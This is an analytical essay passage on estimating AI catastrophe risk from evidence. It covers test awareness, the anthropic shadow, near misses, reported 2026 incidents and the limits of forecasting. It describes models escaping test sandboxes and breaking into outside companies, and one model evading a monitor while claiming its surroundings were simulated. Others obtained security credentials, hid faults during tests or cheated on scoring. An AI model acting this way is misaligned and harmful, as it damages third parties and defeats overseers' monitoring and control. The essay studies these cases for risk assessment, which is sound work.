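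Models that recognise a test do not necessarily behave differently in it, however. *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026) collects several results that support this. In 2025, Sheshadri and colleagues compared how often 25 models complied with requests in one setting and in the other, and found a gap of more than 1% in only five. In 2026, Knecht and colleagues found that models' stated suspicions of being tested had little effect on their behaviour. But *Xeno-Interpretability* cites tests for scheming (the covert pursuit of goals that a model's developers did not intend) in which explicit reasoning about being tested can reduce covert actions, and removing that reasoning can increase them. These mixed results are less surprising if, as *Xeno-Interpretability* suggests, evaluation awareness is a collection of loosely related abilities and habits that different experiments detect in different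 ways.

The value of a clean test result depends heavily on which of these findings is typical. Suppose again that a model has a 20% prior probability of being badly disposed, and that safe models always pass. A badly disposed model has an 80% chance of recognising the test, and the test catches 90% of those that don't recognise it. If one in five of the models that recognise the test hide their faults, the test still catches 76% of the bad ones, and a pass lowers the probability that a model is bad to 5.7%. If all of them hide their faults, the test catches only 18%, and a pass lowers the probability to 17%.

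The figure of one in five from the study of 25 models doesn't fit this calculation, which requires the share among badly disposed models. The study surveyed ordinary models, and a model with no faults to hide can recognise a test and still behave as usual. The reassuring results are therefore weaker evidence than they look, but they are still evidence, because some models in such surveys do have faults that a change of behaviour could hide.

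Evidence from real use partly avoids this problem. Millions of people use these models every day, and they would notice if a model behaved well only in tests, unless it often mistook real use for a test. This is a good reason to trust the record on minor harms, which a faulty model could cause at any time. The record is less reassuring about a catastrophe, because a model waiting for a chance to take control would have reason to behave well in ordinary use too.

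### The anthropic shadow

Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010) argue in *Anthropic Shadow* that people who estimate risks from past events underestimate any risk that could have killed them, because nobody would be left to look back on human extinction. "Anthropic" here refers to the conditions that must hold for observers to exist, not to the company.

Their simplest case is a single possible catastrophe, such as the eruption of a supervolcano. Let P be the probability that it happens in a given period, and Q the probability that it wipes out humanity if it does. (The paper uses Q for the probability of survival.) The chance of extinction is PQ, so the chance that anyone is left to look back is 1 − PQ. The chance that an eruption happens and people survive it is P(1 − Q). Among the histories that leave observers, the proportion with an eruption is therefore P(1 − Q) ÷ (1 − PQ). Dividing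 the true probability P by this proportion gives what Ćirković and colleagues call the overconfidence parameter:

overconfidence = (1 − PQ) ÷ (1 − Q)

Suppose an eruption has a 50% chance of happening (P = 0.5) and a 90% chance of killing everyone if it does (Q = 0.9). Of 100 inhabited planets, 50 would have no eruption, 5 would have one that people survive, and 45 would have one that kills everyone. Historians on the 55 planets that still have people would find an eruption on 5 of them, or 1 in 11. The true chance was 1 in 2, 5.5 times as high. This factor grows without limit as Q approaches 1. Ćirković and colleagues conclude that history gives no grounds for confidence about events that would certainly kill everyone.

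Ćirković and colleagues apply this to an argument that particle colliders are safe. The physicists Hut and Rees had reasoned that cosmic rays have struck the Earth and the Moon for about 4.5 billion years, at higher energies than any collider could reach, without setting off a disaster. Ćirković and colleagues answer that if cosmic rays had set one off, nobody would be here to discuss it. They prefer a method by Tegmark and Bostrom that uses the ages of planets. If such disasters were common, most observers would live on planets that formed early, but the Earth formed rather late. On that basis, such disasters happen less than once in a billion years.

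*Against Anthropic Shadow* uses a game of Russian roulette to show the flaw in the shadow argument. Suppose a player picks one of two revolvers at random. One has a bullet in one of its six chambers and the other has bullets in five. The player pulls the trigger once and survives. Survival was five times as likely with the safer gun, so the chance that the player picked it rises from 1/2 to 5/6. This is true even though the player could not have observed their own death.

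*Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow* (Thomas, 2024) makes the same point about the supervolcano. If P is one half, survivors should expect to find eruptions in about 1 period out of 11. But finding that frequency does not mean they should think P is one half, because their survival is itself evidence for a low rate.

A small example shows how the two effects combine. Suppose people look back over 11 periods, find one eruption, and compare the hypothesis that P is 1/2 with the hypothesis that it is 1/11. Q is 0.9 as before. The chance of surviving all 11 periods is about 0.14% at the high rate and 39% at the low one, so survival favours the low rate by 281 to 1. Among histories in which people survive, exactly one eruption is about four times as likely at the high rate (39% against 10%), which is the effect that Ćirković and colleagues noticed. Together, these favour the low rate by about 72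 to 1. Once the number of eruptions is known, the chance that none of them was fatal is the same for every value of P, so it doesn't affect the comparison. The people can therefore use the observed frequency just as they would for a coin.

Thomas also considers Jill, who lives on Mars and studies the Earth from there. Jill would exist even if everyone on Earth had died, so she could have observed any eruption, however deadly. She estimates the rate of eruptions from how often they have happened. Jack, who lives on Earth, can know everything that Jill knows about its history. The only difference is that he knows he is Jack, and Thomas sees no reason for that to change his estimate. The comparison with survivorship bias fails for a related reason. A researcher who seeks out centenarians and finds that none has had a fatal heart attack learns nothing about whether their diet is healthy. But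 if the researcher had picked the same people at random when they were young, their survival would be good evidence that it was.

*SSA rejects anthropic shadow, too* applies the two best-known theories of how to reason about one's own existence to the Cold War, and finds that neither supports the anthropic shadow. Suppose the conflict had either a 99% or a 10% chance of ending in extinction, and that the two were equally likely beforehand. The self-sampling assumption weights each world by its ordinary probability, then treats a person as a random observer within it. The self-indication assumption gives extra weight to worlds with more observers. After survival, both theories give odds of 90 to 1 in favour of the lower risk, because survival was 90 times as likely in that case. They agree because every world that fits the evidence in this example has the same population. The two theories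 can still disagree when populations differ, so this argument against the anthropic shadow is strongest for a single world with a known history.

The dispute over the anthropic shadow has little practical importance for AI. If AI had carried a steady 10% chance of extinction each year since ChatGPT appeared, the chance of surviving these four years would be 66%. Someone who started out thinking this hypothesis and the hypothesis of no risk were equally likely would now lower the probability of the dangerous one from 50% to about 40%. Someone who believes in the shadow would leave it at 50%. With a 1% annual risk, the disagreement is between 49% and 50%. Such differences would become large over millions of years, but frontier AI has no such history, and Ćirković and colleagues themselves say that the deep past is generally little help with human-made hazards. The shadow also doesn't apply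 to events that leave people alive, such as the intrusions into company systems that three AI developers acknowledged in 2026.

### Testing a theory that predicts quiet

People can explain the absence of AI disasters so far by saying that past systems were too weak or that models are hiding their faults, but a critic may reasonably ask what observation would count against such a view. Barnett and colleagues make this complaint about Yudkowsky and Soares. They write that a theory is "functionally unfalsifiable" if it makes predictions about future superintelligent systems but no testable ones about earlier systems. Yudkowsky and Soares consider the friendliness of today's chatbots weak evidence, because developers trained them to seem friendly. Barnett and colleagues answer that the same reasoning could make anything look like a plot. A coworker who brings home-made cookies to the office may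 be generous or may be planning to poison everyone, but the second idea is implausible without specific evidence of a plot.

Yudkowsky had dealt with an earlier version of this charge in the 2024 essay, a dialogue about a Ponzi scheme, a fraud that pays old investors with new investors' money. The scheme's spokesman points out that everyone who withdrew after two years got back 144% of what they put in. He calls it empirical to expect the same in future and dismisses talk of fraud as theory. Yudkowsky answers that both predictions need a theory. Expecting further profits means assuming that the manager is honest, and nobody has observed either his honesty or a plan to cheat. An honest manager and a dishonest one would both have made the payments so far, so the choice between them has to rest on other knowledge, such as how hard it is to earn 20% every year.

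The spokesman then complains that the fraud theory is unfalsifiable, because it gives no date for the collapse. But a claim can be easier to refute than its rival and also less likely to be true. Yudkowsky gives the example of two people who disagree about a coin, one saying that it always lands heads and the other that it is fair. A single toss of a fair coin has an even chance of refuting the first claim and cannot refute the second, but this is no reason to think that coins always land heads.

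This is correct as a point about likelihoods, and it is the same point as Russell's chicken. The essay also accepts that simple extrapolation is sometimes best. Anyone who has measured the mass of the electron many times should expect the same result next year, since no deeper knowledge suggests otherwise. But the Ponzi scheme can't show how much to worry about AI. People suspect a fund with impossibly steady returns because they know of many similar funds that turned out to be frauds. Hardly anyone poisons an office, so they don't suspect the coworker. In both stories the friendly behaviour has a likelihood ratio close to 1, so the conclusion comes from the prior. For AI, neither side has a list of past systems that behaved well until they could take over, or that could have taken over and never did.

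It is also unclear how many people hold the view the spokesman represents. One later reviewer of the essay thought the argument had been circulating in public debate, while another had looked for people who made it and found none. Barnett and colleagues make a less crude argument, that the causes of good behaviour will persist. This is a theory about how training works that evidence could support or undermine.

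A theory that predicts everything seen so far exactly as well as its rivals may still be right, but observing AI systems gives no reason to favour it, so its supporters need other arguments. Yudkowsky and Soares do claim support from observation, citing six kinds of misbehaviour that they say fit their theory, including blackmail by one Anthropic model and cheating on coding tasks by another. If such misbehaviour supports the theory, good behaviour in the same situations must count against it. Barnett and colleagues reply that the six kinds are rare and look like human failings, whereas the theory was about alien motives. But by the same reasoning, if good behaviour supports their own view, misbehaviour must count against it.

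Supporters of the theory sometimes say that an outcome can be easier to predict than the path to it. For example, a chess beginner will lose to a champion, though nobody can predict the moves. This is a fair reason not to demand a date, but supporters should still be able to make some predictions, because a good theory of an outcome usually has implications for what happens before it. An astronomer who expects an asteroid to hit the Earth can say where in the sky it will be next month, and a climate model that gives a temperature for 2100 also gives one for 2040.

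A fair version of the theory would therefore make advance predictions about systems that cannot yet cause a catastrophe, and these predictions would have to differ from what critics expect. Yudkowsky's stages suggest a few. As models become more capable, the gap should widen between how they behave in situations they classify as monitored and how they behave otherwise. When developers train a model to stop some visible misbehaviour, part of it should return in situations the model no longer classifies as tests. Models able to evade control in small ways should sometimes do so. The theory's supporters also need to name a level of capability at which a continued clean record would begin to count against it, or they can always say that the threshold lies further ahead.

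The evidence on these predictions is still thin. The experiments that removed models' reasoning about tests fit the theory, while the finding that 20 of 25 models behaved almost identically in both settings fits the critics' view better. Neither result shows whether the gap in behavior between settings is growing as models become more capable, which would be more informative than the size of the gap in any one generation.

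The critics, Barnett and colleagues, think the most plausible future risks have direct precedents in existing systems, such as flattering users or exploiting flaws in how a task is scored. If so, fixes that work in one generation of models should mostly work in the next, and serious failures should look like larger versions of familiar ones. A serious failure with no milder precedent in weaker models would be strong evidence against this view.

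## What near misses and smaller incidents show

In September 1977 a relief valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio, and the reactor began to lose cooling water. It was running at only 9% power, and the operators found the problem in about 20 minutes. Eighteen months later the same kind of valve stuck open at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, where the reactor was near full power. The operators took more than two hours to find the problem, and about half of the core melted.

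Davis-Besse was a near miss, an incident that could have caused much greater harm if one or a few conditions had been different. It showed that a valve could stick and that operators could misunderstand what they saw, but a count of meltdowns would have left it out. The partial failures that come before catastrophes are often common enough to count, even though catastrophes themselves may be too rare.

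### Counting the barriers that were left

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has studied such events since 1979 in its Accident Sequence Precursor programme. Its analysts start from something that really happened, such as a stuck valve or a failed pump, and take it as given. They then use a model of the plant to calculate the chance that every remaining barrier between that event and a damaged core would have failed too. The event counts as a precursor if this chance is at least one in a million, and as a significant one if it is at least one in a thousand. Adding up the chances gives an expected number of accidents, even for years in which there were none:

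expected accidents = number of precursors × average chance that the remaining barriers fail

If there were ten precursors a year, each with an average 1 in 1,000 chance of leading to an accident, we would expect about one accident a century. If the average chance were one in a million, we would expect one every 100,000 years. Nuclear engineers can estimate this chance because a reactor has a known set of pumps, valves and generators with long maintenance records. Nobody has a comparable list of what would have to fail for a misbehaving AI model to cause a catastrophe.

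People tend to find near misses reassuring unless they analyze them. In *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk* (2008), Robin Dillon and Catherine Tinsley asked participants, including students and NASA staff, to judge a manager who had skipped checks before launching an uncrewed spacecraft. The mission succeeded in one version and failed because of a design flaw in another. In a third, the flaw appeared but the craft survived because the sun happened to be in the right place. Participants rated the lucky manager about as highly as the successful one, and higher than the one whose mission failed, although all three had made the same decisions.

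It is sometimes reasonable to be reassured by a near miss. If a barrier stopped the accident as its designers intended, the event is some evidence that the barrier works. It is a mistake to be equally reassured when the accident was avoided by luck. In later experiments with Matthew Cronin, Dillon and Tinsley found that people became more careful when the description of a near miss stressed how close the harm had come. Two accounts of the same near miss can therefore have opposite effects on their readers, as happened with the AI incidents of 2026.

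### The break-ins of 2026

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could exploit software weaknesses. The models escaped their isolated test environment, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, to look for answers to the test. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) calls this a "warning shot" and acknowledges that the models took dangerous actions no human had directed.

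Anthropic then searched its own test records and eventually found four cases in which its Claude models had broken into real organisations' systems. According to Anthropic, the same outside partner had built all four tests and had mistakenly left them connected to the internet, although Claude had been told they were not. Meta disclosed a similar case and blamed the same contractor, Irregular, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). Google confirmed in September that its Gemini model had entered three companies' systems, according to The Indian Express. The UK government's AI Security Institute reported another case. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the testers in that case had deliberately given Claude internet access, and the model then took unauthorised actions.

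None of these events did damage close to that of a catastrophe. The OpenAI models ran their own code on 41 Hugging Face servers and downloaded four private code repositories, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). The damage stayed small partly because the models were only trying to score well on a test. Anthropic found that Claude likewise never pursued anything beyond the exercise it had been given. Hugging Face also noticed the intrusion and shut it down, and OpenAI was still able to stop the tests and lock away the model mainly responsible once its staff knew what was going on.

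AI developers can rerun an incident to see how else it might have ended, which nuclear engineers cannot do with an accident. Anthropic reran its models from chosen points in the original records. In one incident, an internal research model had stopped its attack as soon as it realised that its target was real. In most of the reruns it continued, so Anthropic concluded that the good outcome may have been luck, although someone who had read only the original record would probably have credited the model's judgement.

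The remaining barriers may also fail together. Suppose a monitor and an emergency stop are the only safeguards left after a model gets out, and each fails one time in ten. If the failures are unrelated, both fail one time in 100. If whatever defeats the monitor also defeats the stop half the time, both fail one time in 20. Incidents in 2026 showed signs of such links. Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository while insisting that its surroundings were simulated. When one of Anthropic's newer monitors was later tested on the record, it accepted the model's reasoning and missed the incident. OpenAI's models obtained credentials for part of the company's security monitoring.

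OpenAI had other safeguards that might have worked, but it had not turned them on. When it repeated the test with the instructions and software of its public product, it found that models were over 100 times less likely to compromise infrastructure. It also calculated that the system it uses to monitor models' reasoning would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in at Hugging Face. These are OpenAI's own estimates, made with hindsight, and a model that had learned about the monitor might behave differently. But they suggest that the chance of the remaining barriers failing depends heavily on choices developers can change within weeks.

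### What kind of failure it was

Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research, regards the OpenAI incident as a reason to take loss of control seriously. He told Fortune (2026) that no human was in the loop, nobody intended the attack and it did real harm. Booth (2026) reports in TIME's *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* that observers consider the incident the first real-world loss-of-control scenario. Experts told Fortune (2026) that safety researchers worry about far worse misbehaviour than this.

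For about ten days the models acted without OpenAI's knowledge, and nobody was directing or restraining them. The company still seems to have had the means to stop them, but it did not know it needed to. The incident fits the definition, as a limited loss of control, if control has to be exercised. If it is enough that someone could have intervened, the incident was a serious lapse of attention instead.

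Heidy Khlaaf, a safety engineer at the AI Now Institute and former OpenAI contractor, describes the incident as a security problem. She told Booth that such isolated environments are "notoriously insecure" and that this one was never truly sealed, whereas nuclear plants often physically disconnect critical systems from the internet. SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* stresses that OpenAI had deliberately reduced the models' usual refusals, so the test measured the most they could do, not how they normally behave. It also warns that such disclosures advertise a model's abilities. That caution was sensible in July, but by late August OpenAI had published a technical report with help from the security firm CrowdStrike, and two independent research groups, METR and Redwood Research, had published their own investigation.

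The computer scientist Cal Newport is sceptical for another reason: the test's creators had already found that models often succeed by exploiting a different weakness from the one they are told to use. He takes this as a sign that language models are unpredictable, not that they are a rogue intelligence. Hobbhahn does not really disagree. He told Scientific American that "rogue" is the right word if it means going far beyond what OpenAI intended, but not if it means the model developed malicious goals.

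A narrower explanation is that the fault lay in how particular companies ran their tests. *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026), an entry in the OECD's database of AI incidents, attributes the Anthropic cases to misconfigured test environments. Anthropic's first report, in July, also called them closer to operational failures. In September, Anthropic revised that view and said the models had shown biased reasoning, by explaining away evidence that their surroundings were real, and recklessness, by taking harmful actions to finish a task. In reruns of the Mythos 5 case, stronger hints that the target was real made the model more likely to mention possible harm but hardly changed what it did, and it stood down only when the evidence was unmistakable.

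The contractor's error gave Claude an internet connection but does not explain what Claude did with it. The error is also irrelevant to the OpenAI case, in which the models broke through the isolation themselves.

### How far the estimate should move

Suppose again that someone starts with an estimate of 20% that a kind of AI system is dangerous, and that a dangerous kind would have had a 50% chance of causing an incident like the one at Hugging Face by now. If a safe kind would have had only a 10% chance, the likelihood ratio is 5 and the estimate rises to about 56%. If a safe kind would have had a 40% chance, the ratio is 1.25 and the estimate rises only to about 24%.

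| Chance of such an incident if the systems are safe | Likelihood ratio | Estimate after the incident | Estimate if there had been none |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 10 | 71% | 12% |
| 10% | 5 | 56% | 12% |
| 25% | 2 | 33% | 14% |
| 40% | 1.25 | 24% | 17% |
| 50% | 1 | 20% | 20% |

Much of the dispute over the incident is about the first column. People who see an ordinary security failure think almost any capable model would have done the same if told to hack, with its usual restraints removed and a weak barrier around it, while people who see a loss of control think a safe model would have stopped at the edge of its task. The last column is a check on hindsight, because anyone who now claims a ratio of 5 should have been ready to lower their estimate to 12% if 2026 had passed without such an incident.

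The day after OpenAI disclosed the event, the research organisation Epoch AI concluded in *OpenAI accidentally hacked Hugging Face* (2026) that the exact details would have been hard to predict but the ability behind it was not a surprise. Several independent tests had already shown that frontier models could find unknown weaknesses in real software and exploit them. In trials by the UK AI Security Institute, the best models consistently took over simulated company networks, a job that would take human experts several working days.

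Such an attack succeeds only if a model is able to carry it out, attempts it, and gets past the barriers. The tests had largely shown that models had the ability, and safe and dangerous models of equal skill would have done equally well on them. The barriers would also have been equally weak for both. Most of the evidence about whether a model is dangerous therefore comes from the attempt, which Epoch AI treats as separate from ability and calls very important.

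The evidence about the attempt is mixed. Models often recognised that hacking real companies was not part of their assignment, and most went on anyway, according to Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026). Of roughly 1,200 agents, a handful considered alerting OpenAI and none did. But some agents refused to take part, and OpenAI traced much of the behaviour to training that had sometimes rewarded models for cheating. Researchers have known about this problem for at least a decade, since a program meant to win a boat race learned to circle and collect the same targets instead.

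Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, wrote in Fortune (2026) that AI developers had long expected an incident like this. Their expectation raises the ratio only if it came from a theory that rival theories contradict. Barnett and colleagues had named the exploitation of scoring flaws as a likely source of trouble, and Yudkowsky and Soares would also expect models to evade control when they can, so the incident does little to favor either view over the other. It is stronger evidence against the beliefs that models would respect the limits of a task without being made to, or that such events happen only in science fiction. A ratio of about 2 seems reasonable for the incident alone, though nobody can derive it from data.

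The other break-ins add less evidence than they would if they were independent. Anthropic's four cases and Meta's came from tests that the same contractor had set up wrongly, and the four Claude models involved had similar training. Five independent incidents with a ratio of 1.25 each would have a combined ratio of about 3 and would raise the estimate from 20% to 43%. If the five were perfect copies of one another, they would count as one and raise it only to 24%. The right estimate is between these figures, because the models did not all act alike. Claude Opus 4.7, for instance, recognised that its target was a real company but assumed that it was allowed to attack it. When Anthropic added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, the model went ahead much less often.

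### What nobody noticed or reported

This evidence covers only incidents that became public. If a company says it knows of no incident, there may have been none, or the company may have failed to detect one. A company that has said nothing may have detected an incident and not disclosed it.

Anthropic's search shows how easily an incident can escape detection. Anthropic first reviewed about 141,000 records of tests in which it believed Claude could have reached the internet, and found three incidents. The review missed a group of records that staff came across in August while preparing material for METR. Those records contained a fourth incident, from January. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million records and found no others as serious. OpenAI did not connect its models to the attack until Hugging Face had announced it. If the target had been a company with weaker defences, both it and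 OpenAI might have missed the attack.

The cluster of disclosures in the summer of 2026 is a poor guide to when the incidents began. Anthropic published its first announcement, *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), nine days after OpenAI's, and urged other developers to search their records too. More searching finds more incidents even when they happen at the same rate.

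People at OpenAI had seen signs of trouble well before July. In late May, one team observed models exchanging messages through an unauthorised channel and reaching the internet without permission. On June 27, a security tool raised an alert, and the staff on call decided the test could continue. In early July, the security team repaired the weaknesses it had found and testing resumed, less than a week before the break-in. OpenAI says the leaders who handled the July repairs did not know about the messages, and that some early signals should have triggered a faster response. The Stack cites a Financial Times report that the company had been warned its training approach could lead to a breakaway hack. The Decoder's *New reports reveal the extent of OpenAI's loss of control* cites a Reuters account that models had shut down monitoring systems in earlier tests. An OpenAI spokesperson told Reuters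 that the reports contained "several inaccuracies" but gave no examples.

The decision of June 27 resembles the judgements in Dillon and Tinsley's experiments, in that something had gone wrong without bad results and the work went on. An anonymous OpenAI employee told Booth that "related incidents have been happening for a while" inside the company. If so, staff already had many chances to get used to them.

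The law did not require OpenAI to disclose any of this. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act require large AI companies to report critical safety incidents, which Booth describes as only those that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do over $1 billion of damage to property. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* instead says the California rule covers only incidents that kill or injure someone or cause catastrophic harm, and excludes the kind of safety test OpenAI was running. The Hugging Face break-in falls outside the rule on either description. Even a reportable incident might stay out of public view, because companies have 15 days to notify a state emergency office and do not have to notify the public.

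Alex Bores, the New York legislator who sponsored the RAISE Act, says the version the legislature passed would have required disclosure, and that the governor signed a weaker one after lobbying by OpenAI and others. Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, still considers his law strong but says the work is unfinished. A high reporting threshold makes the official record nearly useless for estimating risk, because it leaves out almost every event short of a disaster. It does appeal to companies, and it spares regulators many trivial reports.

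In the earlier example, an incident had a 60% chance of happening if the system was dangerous and a 30% chance if it was safe. If the public learned of every incident, hearing of none lowered a 20% estimate that the system was dangerous to 12.5%. If developers detect half of all incidents and disclose half of those, hearing of none lowers the estimate only to 18.7%. In July, KQED listed companies that had disclosed no such failures, including Meta and Google DeepMind, and cautioned that this did not mean none had occurred. Both companies disclosed break-ins within the next two months.

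The Future Society's *Serious AI Incident Prevention & Preparedness*, which summarises a December 2025 meeting of 36 experts, compares definitions of an incident that cover only proven damage with broader ones that include near misses and hazards. Narrow definitions miss early warnings, but broad ones can make those warnings hard to find among less important reports. The summary recommends a broad definition, with mandatory reports for severe incidents and voluntary channels for near misses. Aviation offers some support for this approach. Since 1976, NASA has collected confidential reports from American pilots and others, who get some protection from penalties in return. An AI company has more to lose than a pilot, because reporting a near miss may damage its reputation or delay a valuable product, so a voluntary channel may attract few reports without similar protection.

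### What warning schemes would count

Intelligence agencies watch for attacks that have not happened by listing in advance the signs they would expect to see, then checking which have appeared. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues adapt this method to AI. In their terms, an "indicator" is a behaviour that could signal a coming loss of control, and an "indication" is documented evidence that the behaviour has occurred. Their seven indicators are scheming, manipulation, deception, self-preservation, unauthorised acquisition of resources, pursuit of unintended goals in new situations, and gradual drift in a model's behaviour.

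The scheme combines indications into warning levels from 0 to 5. At Level 1, the indications appear only in research or controlled tests. Level 2 includes isolated incidents in real use, and Level 3 requires several incidents with a consistent pattern. Signs of Level 4 include widespread incidents, three or more indicators in a single case, strategic concealment and measurable harm. At Level 5, control has broken down, corrective measures do not work and the harm is large.

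The Hugging Face incident is hard to place on this scale. It arose in a controlled test, which suggests Level 1, but it did measurable harm to another company, which is a feature of Level 4. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues published the scale in February 2026, five months before the incident, and its lower levels don't allow for harm that spreads beyond a test.

Recording only whether an indicator has appeared is also of limited use. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues report that all seven already have, in experiments and in real use, so another example of deception or resource acquisition would add little. A rate would be more informative, because it includes the occasions when a model could have done harm and didn't, which a list of incidents leaves out. In Anthropic's simulated repeat of the Mythos 5 incident, that model took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and two newer models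 did so about 30% of the time. The newer models acted harmfully only after correctly stating that their surroundings were simulated, so Anthropic is cautious about what the improvement means.

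## Whether probabilities can be given for events without precedent

The calculations so far mostly started from an assumed prior of 20%. People who debate AI policy also quote numbers of this kind. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two computer scientists at Princeton University, argue that governments should not base policy on these numbers. They accept that a unique event can have a probability, and they don't object to academics or companies forecasting human extinction.

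They say a forecaster can try to convince a sceptic by pointing to similar past cases, a trustworthy model of how the event comes about, or a personal record of good judgement. They argue that none of these works for extinction from AI. They also argue that a government needs reasons its citizens can accept before it restricts what they do. If they announced an 80% chance that aliens will land within ten years, people would ask them for evidence.

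### Choosing a reference class

A reference class is the set of past cases someone uses to estimate the chance of a new one. Insurers estimate a driver's risk from the accidents of similar drivers. They could define similarity by city, age or type of car, and Narayanan and Kapoor suggest that the choice might change the estimate by about 20%, which an insurer can tolerate. There are no past cases of extinction from AI. People have proposed animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and deadly accidents as substitutes, but Narayanan and Kapoor think none of these is evidence about whether anyone will build a superintelligent system or lose control of it.

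The substitute classes also give very different probabilities. Scott Alexander gives two examples in *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy*, on his blog Astral Codex Ten. There have been about a hundred major inventions since agriculture, and none has killed everyone. About a dozen times, a more intelligent human species has followed a less intelligent one, and by his count the older species disappeared every time. The table adds a third class, past predictions of doom, with a made-up count of 200, and applies Laplace's rule of succession to each class.

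| Reference class | Record | Chance in the next case |
|---|---|---|
| Major inventions | 0 of 100 killed humanity | 1% |
| More intelligent species following less intelligent ones | 12 of 12 older species disappeared | 93% |
| Predictions that humanity was about to end | 0 of 200 came true | 0.5% |

The highest estimate is almost 190 times the lowest, although all three are for the same event. Small changes in how a class is described also matter. If the second class covers every meeting between a more capable species and a less capable one, the rate drops sharply, because most of the animal species that humans have met still exist. The third class mixes religious prophecies with physicists' warnings about nuclear war, and separating them would leave far fewer cases.

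According to Alexander, users of the web forum LessWrong call this kind of argument "reference class tennis". Hájek argues in *The reference class problem is your problem too* that versions of the reference class problem affect not only frequency interpretations of probability but also others, including the view that probability is a degree of belief. According to *Resolving the reference class problem at scale*, statistical tools can reduce the problem for people who make many predictions at once, but cannot solve it for an individual case.

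The philosopher Hans Reichenbach recommended choosing the narrowest class with reliable statistics. That doesn't help with AI, because the class of systems able to overpower humanity is empty. A more useful test is whether further facts about the case would change the estimate. In Astral Codex Ten's *In Continued Defense Of Non-Frequentist Probabilities*, Alexander remarks that AI is more likely to destroy the world than a new way of cracking walnuts is. Anyone who agrees should not treat AI as a typical invention. AI also differs from a typical successor species, because people design and train AI systems and decide when to release them, and no earlier species did that with its successors. The best class would consist of cases that share the relevant causes with the new one, but people disagree about which causes are relevant for AI.

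Another option is to take a weighted average of the classes. Giving the inventions 90% of the weight and the successor species 10% produces an estimate of about 10%. With weights of 99% and 1%, the estimate is about 2%. Nearly all the disagreement is then about how much weight to give the species analogy, which is at least a clearer question than which class is correct.

The best reply to Narayanan and Kapoor is that some events are more unusual than others, which they accept. Every election and every war is unique in some respects. *Improving Geopolitical Risk Assessments* describes tournaments, run with US intelligence funding from 2011 to 2015, in which thousands of volunteers gave numerical probabilities for such events, including who would become president of Russia in 2012. Narayanan and Kapoor agree that forecasting works in geopolitics but consider AI extinction much further from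 anything in the past. They are right that its probability can't be derived from a reference class alone, but that is not a reason to think the probability is low. Alexander imagines astronomers spotting an alien starship a hundred miles long on its way to Earth. Nobody would conclude that the ship was safe because there was no base rate for such an event.

### Models in place of past cases

Scientists can estimate the risk of a civilisation-ending asteroid even though no human has seen such an impact. Thousands of small impacts show how frequency falls as energy rises, and scientists extend this pattern to larger impacts. They then use physics and data from nuclear weapons tests to work out how much energy would throw up enough dust to darken the sky and ruin harvests worldwide. The risk is the frequency of impacts above that energy.

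Narayanan and Kapoor argue that AI has nothing comparable to the physics of asteroid impacts, because the outcome depends on technical progress and on how people govern AI. Some researchers have tried to predict how much computing power human-level AI would need by assuming that it must match the human brain's. That assumption is much less certain than the asteroid physics, and it doesn't address whether people would keep control.

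A defender of forecasting could answer that engineers estimate the risk of a meltdown by breaking it into steps, and that the same can be done for AI without a complete theory. Suppose a catastrophe requires that someone builds a capable enough system, that it has harmful goals, that its developers fail to notice them, that it escapes their control, and that nobody stops it afterwards. If each step has a 50% chance given the ones before, the total probability is about 3%. If each has an 80% chance, the total is 33%, and if each has a 25% chance, it is 0.1%. Moderate disagreement about each step can therefore produce totals that differ by a factor of more than 300. The exercise is still useful because it shows which steps people disagree about, and some of those steps can be studied. But it tends to leave out routes to catastrophe that nobody has thought of.

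The model may also be wrong. Narayanan and Kapoor quote the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who holds that this possibility is often the largest factor in estimates of unlikely disasters. They add that a model can't be used to estimate the chance that it is wrong, so the final figure must include a guess. Asteroid estimates have this weakness too, but less so, because they rest on well-tested physics.

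A reader's comment under their essay raises a further difficulty, which is that a forecast of AI risk has to assume something about what governments and companies will do. The chance of an asteroid impact if nobody tries to prevent it is well defined, because it doesn't depend on people. Suppose the risk from AI is 10% if governments do nothing and 1% if they act, and a forecaster thinks there is an 80% chance that they will act. The forecaster's overall estimate is then 2.8%, but if governments took that figure as a reason to do nothing, the risk would be 10%. Policymakers need the two conditional probabilities, and a single published probability doesn't show them.

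### Scoring forecasts of rare events

A forecaster who has neither a reference class nor a model can still ask to be trusted because of past successes. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that skill in one field may not carry over to another. For example, an excellent election forecaster who predicted an alien landing without giving evidence would convince nobody. They also argue that the usual methods of scoring forecasts cannot detect large errors in forecasts of rare events.

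The most common method is the Brier score, which is the average of (f − o)², where f is the forecast probability and o is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. If the true probability is p, the expected score is:

p(1 − p) + (f − p)²

The first term is the same for every forecaster. The second penalizes error in the forecast probability and depends on the absolute difference between f and p, which is tiny for rare events even when the forecast is wrong by a factor of a hundred.

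Suppose Ruth gives each of 100 rare events a 1% chance, and Paul gives each 0.01%. Paul is right, and none of the events happens. Ruth's Brier penalties add up to 100 × 0.01² = 0.01, and Paul's to almost nothing. Both then forecast another event, whose true probability is 50%. Ruth says 50% and Paul says 60%, which adds 0.1² = 0.01 to his expected penalty. This one modest error cancels his whole advantage from the 100 rare events. Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, likewise warn that Brier scores put too much emphasis on questions with a high base rate.

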